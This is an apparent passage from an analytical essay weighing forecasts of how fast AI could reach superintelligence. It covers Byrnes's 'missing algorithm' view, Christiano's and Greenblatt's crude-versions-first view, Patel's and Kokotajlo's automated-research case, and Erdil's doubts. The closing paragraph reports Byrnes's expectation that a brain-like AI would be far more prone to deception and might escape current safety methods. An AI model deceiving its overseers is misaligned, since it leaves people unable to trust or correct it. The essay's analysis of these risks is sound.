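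The mathematical results of the autumn did not change his position. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still describes the brain's algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs". In July he had written that language models will never manage a certain kind of figuring things out, especially over long periods, but that he struggles to turn this into concrete predictions. This is a serious weakness, because critics cannot test the claim until he names a task. The billion-dollar company is the clearest test he has offered.

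### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do a thousandth of that in 23 days at full efficiency. He thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which forecasts that language models will reach superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years.

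Byrnes gives two reasons for expecting so short an interval. A system that does not copy people has to work its way up to human understanding, and whatever gets it that far should take it further with little extra work, as happened with AlphaZero. Developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. He challenges anyone who expects slower progress to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive results but prevent superintelligence for hundreds of person-years.

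Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what human-level AI needs. Greenblatt replies that the first working version might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and so run only on a large cluster. There it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also make an early version useful sooner by training it on human text or combining it with a language model. Greenblatt estimates that even in go, getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

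Whether this bottleneck would last depends on how quickly researchers make a new method efficient. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that they usually get close to the limit of a method's efficiency fast. He estimates that, leaving aside the transformer, better learning algorithms have increased training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning to the hardware and 8× from better data.

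These factors are guesses, and Byrnes doesn't think the history of language models is strong evidence about a different kind of AI. But if he is roughly right, Greenblatt's inefficient early version would not stay inefficient for long.

### Apes, humans and crude first versions

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this disagreement to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. One of Yudkowsky's main arguments is that a small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in what it achieves. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, but only humans developed science and technology.

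The safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This "slow" takeoff is still very fast, at 19% growth a year. Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a worse version of general AI would already have a huge effect. Where many people compete to improve something, they should also find most of the large gains early. Nuclear weapons are the main historical exception, and they produced one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

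Christiano replies to the argument from apes that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. AI developers do select for useful work, so an AI at the equivalent stage should be far more useful than a chimpanzee. His reply is good for systems that developers can train directly on the work they want, and language models became useful well before they could match experts. But it is weaker if developers don't know which ability to train for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, ends only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff.

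Byrnes has a better answer to the claim that crude versions matter. A brain-like system with a toddler's abilities would be a scientific marvel, but it would have to compete for money and attention with language models that write software, so it might stay obscure until shortly before it overtook them. The best response is Greenblatt's suggestion to combine the two methods, though this works only if the new algorithm is compatible with language models.

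Byrnes also doubts that crowded fields find their large gains early. He argued that a solution may be hard to find yet simple afterwards. People took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and in 2025 he observed that the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. The proof of November 2026 partly supports him, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. But the same proof counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines and software libraries.

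### Speed without a missing ingredient

AI could also advance abruptly without any new kind of algorithm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarised the possibilities in 2014:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Byrnes expects a jump because the right algorithm would make recalcitrance low. Others expect one because AI systems will do the research themselves, which would raise optimisation power faster than the problems get harder.

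Dwarkesh Patel recently adopted this view. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

The progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. Models solved hard problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, and he thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model.

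His main example is the transformer. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had identified attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, automated researchers that continuously combined known ideas might have found it sooner than people did.

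The example is plausible but benefits from hindsight. We now know that attention was the idea to build on, but a researcher in 2015 would have had many other promising combinations to try. The example also shows a crowded field missing a large gain, contrary to Christiano's expectation, though only for about two years.

### Three objections to automated research

Some critics doubt that AI research is checkable enough. Patel replies that pretraining loss is easy to measure, and that other measures, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, would apply to any kind of AI. Patel also paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than architecture did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, work that AI researchers can do without experts from other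 fields. Patel's reply is a good one for pretraining, but it applies less well to skills such as video editing, Patel's own example, which have no comparable measure.

Computing power is a harder constraint, because automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. Small experiments can miss gains that grow with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gains grow this way. Byrnes gives another example, a mistake in how researchers balanced model size against data, which they corrected only in 2022, partly because finding it required many very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithms whose gains depend on scale could count for or against rapid progress through software alone, depending on other assumptions.

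Diminishing returns could slow the process too. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the effective research effort by e and the work needed for the next doubling by k. Each doubling then takes k/e times as long as the last. If e is 2 and k is 1.5, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first took six months, any number of doublings would fit within two years, until the software reached some limit. But if a shortage of chips for experiments reduced e to 1.3, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before. Moderate disagreements about e and k can therefore lead to very different forecasts.

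### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

On 27 November, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) presents a software-only singularity as their main point of disagreement. In this scenario, AI systems keep improving AI over many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data.

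Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, because he finds the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for so much data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both regard the gap between their probabilities as fairly small and think the risk already calls for serious planning.

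Erdil illustrates such an explosion with ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about twofold. The evidence so far shows that AI can speed up research, but not that the effect will grow tenfold.

Christiano is now closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. Christiano's main reason is that automation could rapidly increase the amount and quality of work on AI. This is compatible with his 2018 argument that weaker systems come first, because they may come only months before the stronger ones.

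### What each view predicts

| View | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Missing algorithm (Byrnes) | Superintelligence comes from an obscure method that needs few chips, while language models still cannot run a large company unaided |
| Crude versions first (Christiano in 2018, Greenblatt) | Any new method does valuable work, probably on large clusters, well before it becomes superintelligent |
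| Automated research (Patel, Kokotajlo) | Progress keeps accelerating at companies with the best models, even if their supply of chips stays fixed |
| Doubts about software alone (Erdil) | AI does more of the research, but without more chips and data the acceleration probably fades |

Christiano currently expects both crude early versions and automated research. A language model that built a billion-dollar company alone would refute Byrnes. A period of rapid progress at a large company would not be enough by itself, because he could say that the missing algorithm had yet to arrive.

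### If language models find the missing algorithm

Patel and Byrnes could both be right if language models lack an important algorithm but can discover it. Byrnes doubts they will do more than help people find it. One reason for doubt, given in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, is that models solved a problem as big as Navier–Stokes before they produced even a small conceptual insight. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis weakens this argument if its way of imitating multiplicity counts as an insight.

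Byrnes's own premises also make automated discovery easier. If a full training run needs ten chips for a few weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could try 10,000 versions at once. The shortage of computing power for experiments is a serious objection to Patel's argument, but it would hardly apply here.

The automated researchers would still have to recognise a promising result. Pretraining loss would be a poor guide, because a brain-like system that did not imitate text might be bad at predicting it. Speed at learning an unfamiliar game would be a better measure, but only if early versions of the algorithm performed well enough to stand out. If they did, the automated researchers could improve them step by step, and the crude versions Christiano predicts would come first. If the algorithm achieved nothing until almost every part was right, it could arrive as abruptly as Byrnes expects, but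 the automated researchers would have few clues for finding it.

If models can find the algorithm themselves, their lack of it delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it, and is a poor reason to expect decades of safety. But the gap still matters. Byrnes says he may not care who discovers the algorithm, because his concern is the AI that would follow. He expects that AI to be far more prone to deception than language models, and safety methods that work on today's models might not work on it.
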